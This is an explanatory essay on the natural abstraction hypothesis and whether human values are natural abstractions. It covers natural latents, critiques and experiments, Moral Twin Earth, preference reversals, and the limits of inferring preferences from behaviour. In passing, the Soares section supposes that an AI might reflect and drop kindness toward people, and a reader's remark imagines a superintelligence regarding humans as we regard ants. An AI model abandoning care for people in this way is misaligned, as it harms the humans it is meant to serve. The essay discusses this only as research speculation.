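*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects natural latents to older work in information theory. Wyner's measure of what two variables share corresponds to the smallest possible mediator, and Gács and Körner's measure corresponds to the largest possible redundant variable. An exact natural latent exists only when the two measures are equal, and for most distributions they aren't.

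Suppose a lamp is on or off with equal probability. Alice's sensor always reads it correctly, but Bob's reads it wrongly 1% of the time. Even this little noise means that no informative quantity is exactly the same in both readings. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* concludes that exact natural latents almost never occur, so the theory depends on approximation. The approximation is good in this case, because "whether the lamp is on" has a mediation error of 0 and someone who sees only Bob's reading has about 0.08 bits of uncertainty left. For a concept like "tree" or "friend", the important question is therefore how large the errors are, and we can't work that out from the theorems.

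Redundancy also has a looser version. Suppose the temperature of a bathroom affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether someone gets goose pimples. Once we have seen the mirror, we learn almost nothing more about the temperature from the goose pimples, and vice versa. But we can't learn the exact temperature from either. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable like this a stochastic natural latent. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), they set out to prove that whenever one exists, an ordinary natural latent exists too, with comparable errors. A step in the proof was invalid, and they published a new proof in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (2026). The mistake did not affect the two theorems about Alice and Bob, because they use the stricter definition throughout.

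In the bathroom example, the ordinary natural latent is roughly "cold enough to fog the mirror", which is much coarser than temperature. Two agents may be able to translate this coarse concept reliably even if one of them actually cares about the exact temperature.

### From shared information to shared concepts

By the theorem, Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, but that function may be infeasible to compute. A securely encrypted letter contains all the information in the original, but a reader without the key can't recover it. Bob's model might contain Alice's concept in a form that is just as hard to extract. The three critics raised this in 2023 as a gap in the theory, since people who hope that AIs will share our concepts usually mean concepts we could recognise.

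Wentworth agreed completely and was already working on it. A commenter on *The Pragmascope Idea* (2022) had made a similar point about neural networks, and Wentworth answered that a further mathematical argument suggested a fairly convenient format. By the time of the 2023 critique, Wentworth thought there was an 80% chance that the argument's central claim was false.

It is also unclear which natural latents an AI would learn. Adragna, a research fellow who studied the hypothesis's assumptions in 2026, points out that a collection of dogs contains a huge number of natural latents. All the dogs share the information that makes them dogs, and any smaller group of them shares information too. Ten dogs form 1013 different groups of two or more. People have words for a few of these groups, such as "terriers", and ignore almost all the rest. The theorems apply equally to every natural latent,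 so they do not explain why a human and an AI would pick out the same few.

Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect convergence. A system that has to pass information through a narrow channel will tend to use the smallest mediator, because anything larger wastes space. A system that has to work when some of its inputs fail will tend to track information that appears in many of them. Both pressures favour natural latents where they exist. This makes convergence plausible but doesn't prove that a particular learning method will find them. Another commenter on *The Pragmascope Idea* thought the theory needed a demonstration that abstractions of this kind make learning more efficient. Wentworth replied that efficient learning was the wrong test, because something can be easy to learn without most learners adopting it. But he accepted that nobody had yet shown that a wide variety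 of learners adopt these abstractions.

### Does the observer matter?

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when two systems share abstractions, it is almost entirely because they are similar. Someone who watches the world through a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue". A honeybee has a concept for the dance that signals nectar some distance away, and humans needed years of study to understand it.

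The essay's clearest example is a game on a grid of 36 black or white pixels. Two systems can move a cursor around the grid and flip pixels. They see the same grid and have the same limited memory, which is too small to store the right move for every situation. They differ only in how they score points. System A scores for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half, while System B scores for white pixels around the edge and black pixels in the middle. The essay predicts that A will form concepts for "top half" and "bottom half", and B for "edge" and "middle". If convergence requires similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, the hypothesis is close to the claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

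Of these conditions, Wentworth accepts only that the systems must interact with mostly the same environment. Different senses delay convergence but do not prevent it. Humans cannot see radio waves or infrared light, but both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. Wentworth says that finding that systems with different goals failed to converge would be one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis. However, their goals must reward fairly general abilities, and the systems must acquire those abilities. A weaker system may use only some of the natural abstractions, and an extremely powerful one could do without them by simulating every particle. Wentworth expects capable systems to use them because they require far less computation.

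This reply accounts for the pixel game, which rewards only one narrow skill, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to test. Without an independent standard for how general a system has to be, a defender can blame any failure to converge on the system's lack of capability.

Another commenter put both systems on the same board. System A then has to predict what B will do, so it has a reason to learn "edge" and "middle" even though it scores no points for them. An AI that works among people similarly has a reason to learn human concepts, whatever its own goals are. This would not show that an AI on a planet without people would ever form those concepts.

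### Experiments and test cases

In 2021, Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. In *The Pragmascope Idea*, he described an instrument he wanted to build, probably a computer program, that would take a trained neural network and list the natural abstractions inside it. Researchers could then compare the lists from different networks. He thought at the time that the core theory was 80% complete.

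In 2023 the three critics objected that many of the theorems then available described what happens at infinite distance, whereas people use concepts at ordinary distances. For example, the speed of a spinning gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but nobody in another galaxy could detect it. The critics also worried that there had been no major experiments after almost two years. Wentworth agreed about the infinite limits, and later said that the finite case had been harder than he expected. The 2025 theorems partly answer the objection about distance, because they apply to two observables at any distance and include explicit error bounds.

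Wentworth replied that the unsettled parts of the theory were exactly those where it was hard to know what an experiment would measure. In one informal experiment, he tried to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells on a grid, and basically failed. In another, he tried to match what two networks had learned about handwritten digits by making small changes to their training data, but a handful of misclassified images dominated the results.

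A test on networks that generate images went better. Wentworth looked at how small changes to a network's internal variables altered the picture. When two separately trained networks produced nearly the same image, the ways it could vary were roughly the same in both. Distant parts of an image also tended to depend on the same few internal variables, as the hypothesis predicts. Wentworth called this testing rough, and did not derive the predictions carefully from the theory. Other researchers have since compared separately trained networks on a much larger scale.

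Progress has been slow, perhaps partly because so few people work on the theory. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time people work on it.

Examples are also scarce, so *A Test Suite for Concepts* proposes a list of concepts on which to test the mathematics. It includes balls in general and one particular ball, dogs in general and one particular dog, oranges, a volume of gas, monogamy and consciousness. A category and an individual may need different treatment, because what all dogs have in common is different in kind from what makes one dog the same animal from day to day.

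Readers have suggested harder cases. Rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats look very different, and may have in common only that one person can sit on them. If so, "chair" depends on the shape and habits of human bodies in a way that "ideal gas" does not. Honesty could be harder still. We do not usually call someone dishonest for putting out poisoned bait for ants, perhaps because we do not think of ourselves as communicating with ants. The reader who suggested this example wondered why a superintelligent AI would think of humans any differently from how we think of ants.

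Numbers cause a different problem. Suppose there are three objects on the floor: a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water. Nobody could discover that there are three by examining only the rug. "Three" is surely a concept that many learners would share, yet it fails the redundancy condition if the observables are the individual objects. Choosing different observables, such as several groups of three things, might fix this. But then the result depends largely on that choice, and the theory provides no rule for making it.

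### What the theory still lacks

In *The Plan*, Wentworth and Lorell call natural latents a major foothold and say they moved on in 2025 to looking for the next one. They list several problems that natural latents leave open, including how agents represent the information that natural latents identify.

Another open problem is how to find the laws that connect high-level variables. The theory might identify temperature and volume as variables to include in a description of a gas, but it offers little help in working out how one changes with the other. A related problem is how to get from a summary back to the details. Knowing the temperature of a gas is not enough to generate a realistic arrangement of molecules in one small region. The arrangement also depends on conditions at the region's boundary, and nobody knows how to generate a realistic boundary either.

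Wentworth and Lorell also want to know why people draw so many technical diagrams as boxes joined by lines, from electronic circuits to charts of which tasks depend on which. If this format suits every natural abstraction, they would like to prove it. One commenter suspects that the format reflects how humans think more than how the world is structured. The commenter's example is methanol, which freezes at −98°C and not −96°C because of a vast number of interactions between molecules. Nobody draws a diagram to explain this because it would need too many arrows for a human to follow. A mind that could follow it might use concepts we would never think of.

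All these problems belong to what Wentworth and Lorell call the territory-first approach, which looks for properties of physical systems that make certain abstractions useful. They also describe a mind-first approach, in which a researcher would train different networks on real-world data and look for representations the networks share, to discover which abstractions the world contains. This would require knowing how structure in the world affects a trained network, ideally before knowing what the structure is. Wentworth and Lorell say they understand this approach much less well than the territory-first one.

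## Is "human values" itself a natural abstraction?

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth made the case for treating human values as a natural abstraction. His argument is older and less formal than the mathematics of natural latents, and he has since stepped back from part of it.

### Trees and branching patterns

The post describes a model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. The model predicts everything these people do because of their values, so it must contain the values in some form. But someone with the simulation would not know which of its numbers represent the values. Someone with a molecule-by-molecule model of a forest would have the same problem finding the trees. Neural networks can't track every molecule, so they have to rely on summaries such as "tree".

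Wentworth argues that "human" is a natural abstraction too, because it summarises what one human can tell us about others far away. This summary divides roughly into parts, and one part is what humans value, much as one part of what we know about trees is how they branch. A system that learns about humans should therefore learn about their values too. Wentworth based his 70% estimate on this reasoning. His largest single doubt was about how to treat a property of a natural abstraction, as opposed to an object like a tree.

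Every tree has a branching pattern, but oaks and poplars branch very differently. Someone who knows that trees have branching patterns knows what to look for in a new tree, but still has to examine it to find out how it branches. If values are like this, an AI will learn that every person has values, but those values may not be alike enough for "human values" to name one thing.

In the 2022 AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth says that a concept like "fish" corresponds to a cluster of similar things. Whales lie near the edge of the cluster, so it has no sharp boundary, but the main ways in which fish vary are still definite. Values may be one of the main ways in which humans vary, which would make them a natural thing to learn about each person even if humanity had no shared set of values.

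### The things people value, and how much they value them

In later forum comments, Wentworth said that his 2020 post had explained his meaning poorly. He endorses the claim that the things people value are natural abstractions, but is agnostic about whether human values themselves are. He said the post's 70% estimate covered the claim about the things people value together with the natural abstraction hypothesis, and that he would now say at least 85%. This revises the original claim, because the post explicitly gave the 70% for a simple representation of human values.

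The higher estimate seems reasonable for ordinary objects. As Wentworth says in the AXRP interview, people care about trees and windows, and hardly at all about fluctuations in quantum fields. Babies also learn the words for ordinary objects from one or two examples. If a baby considered every possible way of sorting pictures made of a million black or white dots into apples and non-apples, it would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled examples to find the right one. Babies must therefore already have some idea of which groupings are likely to have names, and that idea must roughly match the one adults have. Since babies and adults have similar brains, this is better evidence that humans will agree with one another than that an AI will agree with humans. It is also less clear how far this evidence applies to things like dignity, which nobody can point at.

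Wentworth doubts that values themselves are natural abstractions, mainly because they can differ so much between cultures. Another commenter thought the same differences might support the claim that the things people value are natural abstractions. Two people who disagree about how much liberty matters, or when to give it up for safety, must share a rough concept of liberty, or they would have nothing to disagree about.

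The difference between the two claims matters whenever people have to give up one thing they value for another, like the town choosing between its oak and a playground. If only the things people value are natural abstractions, an AI could understand both options perfectly and there could still be no fact about which is better for it to find. One commenter compared natural abstractions to a menu of possible norms, which doesn't determine the norms to choose.

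Another commenter pointed out that "human values are a natural abstraction" can mean two things. It might mean that civilisations that had never met us would form the concept, as they would the concept of a sphere. Or it might mean that anyone who dealt with humans would form it, as they would a concept of the shape of a human body. The commenter thought the first claim was false and the second probably mostly true. Even so, there might be several valid ways to say what one person values, and several more to combine the values of different people.

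If minds that had never learned about humans would not converge on human values, developers can't expect an AI to adopt those values just because its training was roughly right. A plan to find the concept of human values inside an AI that has learned about humans requires only that such an AI form the concept.

The interview also suggests a test for whether a word lacks a natural abstraction: people who use it keep getting confused, because no two of them have quite the same concept. "Human values" does badly on this test. In *The ambiguity of human values is a feature not a bug* (November 2025), Wentworth calls the phrase a placeholder for something he can't yet make fully clear, distinct from preferences, morals, goals and emotions. He expects to fill it in as he comes to understand the structure of the mind. Using a word this way is reasonable in research, and people were no doubt confused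 about "force" before Newton. But for now, nobody can check whether an AI has found the right thing.

### Values within one life

Even if people differ, each person's values could still be a definite pattern. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell compare them to a computer-generated object that exists only on a television screen. A viewer can recognise the object from one moment to the next, predict that a shiny spot will still be there later, and notice a scratch she had missed. The object is real enough to learn about because "one object, seen from many angles" is a compact description of the images. A person's values are real in the same sense if they compactly describe the reward signals in that person's brain.

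This gives Wentworth and Lorell a way to separate a change in someone's values from a change in that person's beliefs about their values. If a viewer notices a scratch on the object shown on the television and finds it in earlier recordings too, only her beliefs have changed, but if the recordings show no scratch, the object has changed. They give ageing and pregnancy as examples of real changes in values, because both alter the reward signals themselves over a long period. If half the screen turns blue, the viewer blames the television, and Wentworth and Lorell treat the rush from a drug as the same kind of fault.

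Commenters questioned both distinctions. A rat that normally finds salt unpleasant will find it rewarding when its body is short of salt. We could say that the rat's values have changed, or that it has always valued keeping its body in balance. One reply was that the more compact description gives the rat's true values. Another commenter pointed out that some people say they love a drug and make plans to get more of it, and don't regard this as a fault in the signal. Wentworth has since said that Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces motivation, has made a compelling case that Wentworth's account of values isn't fully right yet.

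It is also hard for one person's values to be a natural latent, because the observables would be different stretches of the person's life, and each would have to reveal the values by itself. A quiet month might show that a woman likes company and hates noise, but reveal very little about how she would feel about a child she has not yet had. A set of values could compactly describe her reward signals over a lifetime even if no single month were enough to infer it.

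### Predicting one value from another

De Font-Reaulx argues that a small sample of someone's values can reveal many of the others. For example, De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin or seen how the cousin behaves towards scorpions, but is highly confident that the cousin does not want one in the bedroom tonight. The prediction works because a scorpion threatens health, and almost everyone values health.

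Many values are instrumental in this way: people value one thing because they expect it to bring about another. For an outcome o that affects other outcomes x₁ to xₙ, de Font-Reaulx proposes that

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is the expected value with respect to x if o happens, minus the expected value if it does not, both calculated from the person's beliefs.

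De Font-Reaulx's example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine because she does not want flu. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that having flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0. She thinks her risk is 4% with the vaccine and 10% without. The impact is then

(−100 × 0.04) − (−100 × 0.10) = 6

If the sore arm is worth −1, being vaccinated is worth 5 to her overall. If she believed she was already immune, the impact would be 0 and she would have no reason to put up with the sore arm.

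An ordinary utility function would represent that Miriam likes being vaccinated and likes being free of flu, but not that she wants one because of the other. De Font-Reaulx thinks this omission has led researchers to underestimate how predictable values are. A system that watched Miriam get her injection might conclude that she finds vaccination rewarding and learn nothing about how she feels about flu. If it also modelled which things she wants as a means to others, it could predict her attitude to disasters that have never happened, for which there is no behaviour to observe.

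This supports the idea that human values have a pattern, but the pattern depends largely on the basic values, r. The formula shows how other values follow from r, but it assumes that we already know r. It also requires an accurate account of the person's beliefs. Suppose Miriam's brother refuses the vaccine. He may dislike flu just as much as she does but think that the vaccine doesn't work, in which case they share a basic value that a good learner could find behind their disagreement. Or he may not mind flu, in which case there is no shared value to find.

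De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do when someone values a thing because of a false belief, such as a smoker who thinks smoking is harmless and would stop if he knew it wasn't. Even if the AI could predict both what the smoker wants now and what he would want if he knew the truth, it would still need to know which of these counts as his values.

### Agreed and contested values

This invented example illustrates how much people have to agree before a shared value becomes a natural latent. Suppose a community's attitude to some practice is a single bit, for or against, and an observer initially thinks both are equally likely. Each member's attitude matches the community's with probability q, independently of whether other members' attitudes match.

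Mediation holds exactly, because each member matches the bit independently. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the bit that remains after we have met one person:

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

| Chance that a person matches the shared value | Chance that two people agree | Uncertainty left after meeting one person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 98% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.95 | 91% | 0.29 bits |
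| 0.7 | 58% | 0.88 bits |

If each member of a community holds the shared value with probability 0.99, as might be true of attitudes to torturing children, the value is nearly a natural latent, and a stranger who met one member would know almost everything about it. If the probability is 0.7, as might be true of attitudes to Sunday trading, meeting one member removes only 0.12 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty. This fits one commenter's suggestion that "human values" should refer only to what the great majority of people agree on, though that definition wouldn't help settle the rest.

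A contested value can still be natural if the observables are crowds. Suppose we ask 101 people, each of whom matches the shared value with probability 0.7, and take the majority answer. We expect about 30 not to match, and the majority is wrong only if at least 51 don't, which happens less than once in 10,000 times. Two crowds of this size will almost always give the same answer, so the value is an excellent natural latent over crowds but a poor one over individuals. Grouping the rolls of a die helps in the same way.

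Whether the value is natural therefore depends on what we count as one observable. An AI that learned the value from crowds would know which way the community leaned, but it would be wrong about three in ten members if it assumed they all leaned that way.

The calculation also assumes that people form their attitudes independently, which they often don't. A comment on *Human Values ≠ Goodness* describes a twelve-year-old who is deeply enthusiastic about a style of clothes because older teenagers and celebrities wear it. If the 101 people had copied their attitudes from three trendsetters, in roughly equal numbers, the survey would contain only three independent opinions, and the majority would be wrong about 22% of the time.

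Now suppose there are two cultures, each with its own bit, and the two bits are independent. Each bit can be a natural latent over crowds from its own culture. But a crowd from one culture, however large, leaves a full bit of uncertainty about the other, so the two crowds have no shared value for us to find. If each crowd contained people from both cultures, and we knew who came from which, we could recover both bits from any crowd. We would then know what each culture values, but we would not have found a value of humanity as a whole.

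Real cultures are probably somewhere in between. Suppose there is also a common human bit, and each culture's bit matches it with probability 0.9. Asking a million people from one culture would reveal that culture's bit almost perfectly, but leave about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the common one. We would have to ask people from other cultures to reduce that uncertainty. An AI trained mostly on writing from a few societies could therefore form a very clear concept of what those societies value and mistake it for a concept of what humans in general value.

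### Does kindness depend on human history?

Many objections to treating human values as natural rest on the claim that these values depend on accidents of human history or biology. In *Niceness is unnatural*, AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that an AI trained among other agents, and rewarded for treating them well, is unlikely to come to care about them as people care about each other. Kindness helped our ancestors have more children, presumably because it made alliances and trust easier. But a reputation for honesty could have had the same effect, as could a mind that others could inspect.

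Minds that did come to care about each other could still differ in many details, such as how patient they are, how they guard against cheats, and how far they adopt each other's goals. Soares also suggests that people feel one another's pain because they understand others with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves. An AI built differently might not develop empathy from the same training. Even if it did become kind, it could change its mind on reflection. For example, it might notice that it was kind only to people in front of its camera, and resolve the inconsistency by giving up kindness instead of extending it to everyone.

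Most of this is about what an AI will want, and an AI can have the concept of kindness without being kind. But the point about details does apply to the concept, since an alien that understood cooperation in general might never think of the particular mixture of patience, sympathy and suspicion that we call kindness. Wentworth thinks niceness and cooperation are more likely than human values to be natural abstractions, but he is not very confident. He agrees with Soares that the human versions may be natural only in a world where most minds are human.

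One commenter replied to Soares that the accidents of our history hardly matter once we know how human minds work now. That seems right for an AI trying to predict people. It can learn what kindness is from people who show it, without knowing why evolution favoured kindness.

A comment on *The Plan − 2025 Update* raises a related objection. It accepts that natural abstractions exist in general, but argues that concepts that depend on the structure of a particular mind are an exception. "Love", "humour" and probably "consciousness" may be natural concepts for humans but much less natural for AIs. An AI that works with people would still have good reason to predict which jokes make them laugh, and could do so without finding anything funny. An AI might therefore still have the concept of humour, but the objection suggests that its version could fail in unfamiliar cases, where a person would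 notice whether they were amused.

The commenter worries more about how values develop. What people come to value as they learn more and reflect may depend on how their minds work, so an AI with a different kind of mind could start from the same values and end up with different ones. One alternative is coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it for longer. The commenter doubts that an AI would form this concept without being taught. Examples of it would be hard to find in any data, since nobody has yet finished the reflection it describes.

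Another commenter expected most concepts to converge but made an exception for morality, because there might be infinitely many equally valid moral systems. There are indefinitely many possible languages too, but a child who grows up in Lisbon learns Portuguese. Similarly, an AI that learned from humans could learn what they value even if many other moralities were just as valid. The commenter's objection is stronger against the idea that minds that had not learned from humans would converge on our values. Having many equally good accounts of what the same people value would be a problem even for an AI trained among us, because it could learn any of them.

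### Moral kinds and Moral Twin Earth

Philosophers have similarly disputed whether the word "good" refers to a natural kind. Their dispute is about claim C, that moral facts exist independently of anyone's attitudes, but the arguments also bear on whether different minds would share the concept of good.

In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, Boyd (1988) starts from scientific realism, the doctrine that scientific theories describe real phenomena and that ordinary scientific methods improve our knowledge of them. He treats moral terms similarly. On his view, "good", like "tiger", refers to a cluster of properties that occur together because something keeps them together. For example, suppose people with friends tend to be healthier, healthy people find it easier to work together, and people who work together make friends. Friendship, health and cooperation would then form a cluster, and we could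 keep learning about it as biologists do about tigers.

A cluster like this would be a good candidate for a natural abstraction, because each part helps predict the others. It could also have fuzzy edges, as "fish" does.

In the early 1990s, Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons challenged Boyd's view with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. "Good" refers to the property that causally regulates how people use the word, whether or not they can describe that property.
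2. There could be another planet where people use "good" to praise things and decide what to do, just as we do, but where a different property regulates their use of it.
3. "Good" would then refer to different properties on the two planets, so we could not really disagree with our twins about what is good.
4. But it seems clear that we could.

If all four premises are right, Boyd's account of what moral words refer to must be wrong. Suppose our use of "good" depends on how well people's lives go, and the twins' use depends on whether people do their duty. A human says it is good to break a promise to save a stranger's house, and a twin says it is not. According to the third premise, they don't really disagree, just as two people don't disagree about whether bats have wings if one means the animals and the other means cricket bats. Yet most people feel that the human and the twin have a real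 moral disagreement.

Väyrynen's *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* (2018) argues that the first premise leaves out part of Boyd's theory. Boyd requires more than a causal link between a word and the thing it refers to. He adds an epistemic constraint, which is roughly that what people say using the word must tend to become more accurate about that thing over time. Väyrynen concludes that the thought experiment never threatened Boyd's theory.

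The second premise is harder to reject because the two cultures with different bits are a small version of Moral Twin Earth. A realist could reply that the twins are talking about the same thing we are and are mistaken about it, but would have to explain why the twins' word refers to that thing.

One explanation is reference magnetism, the philosopher David Lewis's idea that some properties are more natural than others ("joints in nature") and therefore easier to refer to. A word may refer to one of these properties even if another fits people's use of the word slightly better. Mark van Roojen, and later Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson, used this idea to answer Moral Twin Earth. According to *The Methodological Implications of Reference Magnetism on Moral Twin Earth* (Mokriski, 2020), the reply is that a highly natural moral property could give the two communities a shared subject despite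 their differences. This would block the third premise.

The reply requires a property natural enough to make up for fitting people's use of "good" less well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each property gets a score for fit and a bonus for naturalness, and that the word refers to the property with the highest total. On Earth, well-being scores 9 for fit and 2 for naturalness, a total of 11. Doing one's duty gets the same total on Moral Twin Earth. A third property fits the use on both planets only moderately well, scoring 7, but its bonus is 5. Its total of 12 is the highest on both planets, so both words refer to it and the disagreement is real. If its bonus were 3, its total would be only 10, and humans and twins would again be talking about different things.

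So the reply works only if there is a moral property natural enough to outweigh the differences in use. One standard of naturalness, from the natural abstraction hypothesis, is how much a property helps with prediction, but nobody has shown that goodness meets it. Even if it did, people can often misjudge the property their word refers to, so an AI that learned "good" from the twins could refer to the right property and still copy their mistakes. Referring to a property is different from what the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts, which is that learners will form the concept and be able to use it.

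Moral words may also keep the same reference for other reasons. *Normative Reference Magnets* (Williams 2018) explains why the reference of "wrong" is stable by combining a general theory of how to interpret people's thoughts with assumptions about what is actually right and wrong. This explanation doesn't rely on the usual form of reference magnetism, but AI developers could use it to check an AI's concept of wrongness only if they already knew what was right.

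One could also reject the fourth premise and accept that we and the twins are talking about different things. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) points out that Boyd himself allowed for communities whose moral inquiries had different subjects, each independent of what the community believed. There would be facts about what is good in our sense and facts about what is good in theirs. But the human and the twin standing outside the burning house would still have to decide whether to break the promise, and knowing what each means by "good" would not settle it.

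## The view that values are constructed, and what each view predicts

On the construction view, a person choosing between two options often has no answer about what to do, just as two people can understand each other perfectly and still have no answer. The main evidence for this view comes from psychology, and a mathematical result about inferring values from behaviour supports it in a different way.

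### Preferences that change with the question

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people to compare bets in two ways. Here is one of their pairs, with names added:

- The safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

On average, the safe bet pays $3.95 and the long shot $3.94.

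In the first experiment, 173 male students looked at pairs like this and chose the bet they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who values one bet more should choose it and also ask more for it. But every time 127 of the students (73%) had chosen the safe bet, they asked more for the long shot. Choosing the long shot but asking more for the safe bet was rare, and 83% of the students never did it.

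The students had clear preferences between the bets. On a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), their preference for the safe bet averaged 3.10 when their prices later contradicted it and 3.06 when they didn't.

Perhaps the students were just careless. To test this, Lichtenstein and Slovic supposed that each student truly ranked the bets in one order but sometimes misreported it, when choosing or when naming a price. The students' answers fell into four groups:

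| | Asked more for the safe bet | Asked more for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Let p be the probability that a student truly prefers the safe bet. If random mistakes explain all the contradictions, then

p(1 − p) = (0.085 × 0.459 − 0.425 × 0.031) / (0.544 − 0.456) ≈ 0.29

where 0.544 is the share of consistent answers and 0.456 the share of contradictory ones. But p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, the value it takes when p is one half. Random mistakes therefore can't explain the results, whatever the students' true preferences were.

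Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people use different methods to price bets and to choose between them. To name a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually not far enough, so the $16 prize raises the price they give the long shot. To choose, they compare the bets directly and focus more on the chances. A second experiment supported this explanation. When the long shot offered a bigger prize relative to the safe bet, people tended to price it higher, but they were no more likely to choose it. Changes in the possible losses affected choices but not prices.

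In the third experiment, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel. They made each choice three times, and before the last one the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers. Six still reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five more did so sometimes. In one interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, a student chose a nearly certain 400 points over a long shot at 1600 all three times. His final prices were 400 for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, exchange it for the safe bet he prefers, and buy that from him for 400. The student would lose 150 points without playing either bet, and the experimenter could then repeat the trades.

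Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed eleven of the students who had reversed their preferences. Six changed their answers after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing how those answers could lose them points. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt.

Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews the decades of research that followed. In a Las Vegas casino, 87% of the gamblers who chose the safe bet in one pair still asked a higher price for the long shot. Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, set out to discredit the finding. They listed thirteen possible objections, including that the experimenters were psychologists, and designed an experiment to address them, but the reversals persisted. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals, but in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

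Slovic contrasts this with weighing two objects. We can put them on opposite sides of a balance or weigh each separately, and both methods show the same one to be heavier. Different ways of measuring a preference often give different answers, and not only in gambling. In one study, people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but to put a higher price on the computer, and 41% of them did both. In another, 67% chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same two programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make them equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

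According to Slovic, results like these suggest that people often construct a preference while they answer. He quotes a baseball umpire who says pitches "ain't nothing till I call them". On this view, someone designing a survey about the environment helps to create the values that the survey reports.

However, Slovic applies this account to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as choosing a career or a surgical treatment. The account gives no reason to think that people construct their preference for $4 over $1, or their horror of torture. The experiments support the construction view mostly for trade-offs, such as the town's choice between its oak and a playground. They don't settle whether the oak, the children and their happiness are natural abstractions.

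### Many explanations of one refusal

Even if someone's behaviour were perfectly consistent, an AI might not be able to tell what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split the explanation of a person's behaviour into two parts. The reward function R gives a score to each action in each situation, according to what the person wants. The planner p turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. If π is the person's policy, a complete list of what they would do in every situation, then

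p(R) = π

An observer who knows π still can't work out p and R, just as someone who knows that two numbers multiply to 12 can't tell whether they are 3 and 4 or 2 and 6.

Suppose Maya declines a slice of cake at a colleague's birthday party, although she eats cake when she is alone. We already know what she would do in every situation, so there is nothing more to learn by watching her. All of these accounts fit:

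| Account | What Maya wants | How she acts on it | What an AI serving that want would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shy | Cake | Loses her nerve in company | Bring her a slice |
| Weak-willed | To avoid sugar | Gives in when alone | Keep cake out of her kitchen |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows a fixed rule: decline in company, eat when alone | Anything |
| Perfect | To do exactly what she does | Always does what she most wants | Keep her behaviour as it is |
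| Perverse | To do anything except what she does | Always does what she least wants | Make her behave differently |

Her friends might give either of the first two accounts. Nobody would take the other three seriously, which are versions of Armstrong and Mindermann's "degenerate" pairs. But Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every possible reward function fits every possible policy, because a planner could always produce the behaviour regardless of the reward. So an AI that knew only her behaviour could not safely serve her. Whatever plan it chose, her reward function might be one for which that plan fell short of the best plan by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

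Occam's razor is the usual way to choose between theories that fit the same data, and it favours the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for Maya's behaviour is 10,000 bits long. The indifferent account needs only that program and a short instruction setting the reward to zero, so it might take 10,050 bits. No account could be much shorter, because every account has to reproduce her behaviour.

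A reasonable account would probably be longer, since it would have to specify exactly how irrational Maya is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of someone's biases would need many such details. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect simplicity to favour the degenerate accounts, but they argue for this conjecture without proving it.

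One critic thinks the conjecture may be false. If Maya's desires and planning produce her behaviour, the shortest program for that behaviour might already contain them. The indifferent account would have to include the same program and add something to it, so it would be slightly longer than the reasonable account. The critic adds that the same reasoning would stop physicists from discovering the laws of nature, since "whatever happens, happens" also fits all the data. This seems a good objection, because the complexity of a reasonable account doesn't show that a simpler one exists.

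But the objection doesn't address a second result, which Armstrong and Mindermann do prove for any reasonable programming language. Suppose Maya's reward function at the party gives 3 to eating the cake and 5 to declining it, and her planner picks the highest score. She declines. If we reverse the signs, so that eating scores −3 and declining scores −5, and give her a planner that picks the lowest score, she still declines. The two accounts are about equally simple, because an instruction to pick the lowest number is no longer than one to pick the highest. Physicists could call the electron's charge positive without changing anything, as long as they did so consistently, but in Maya's case the sign determines whether the AI gives her what she wants or the opposite.

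Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these. People make such assumptions all the time, and Maya's friends would probably agree about whether she was shy.

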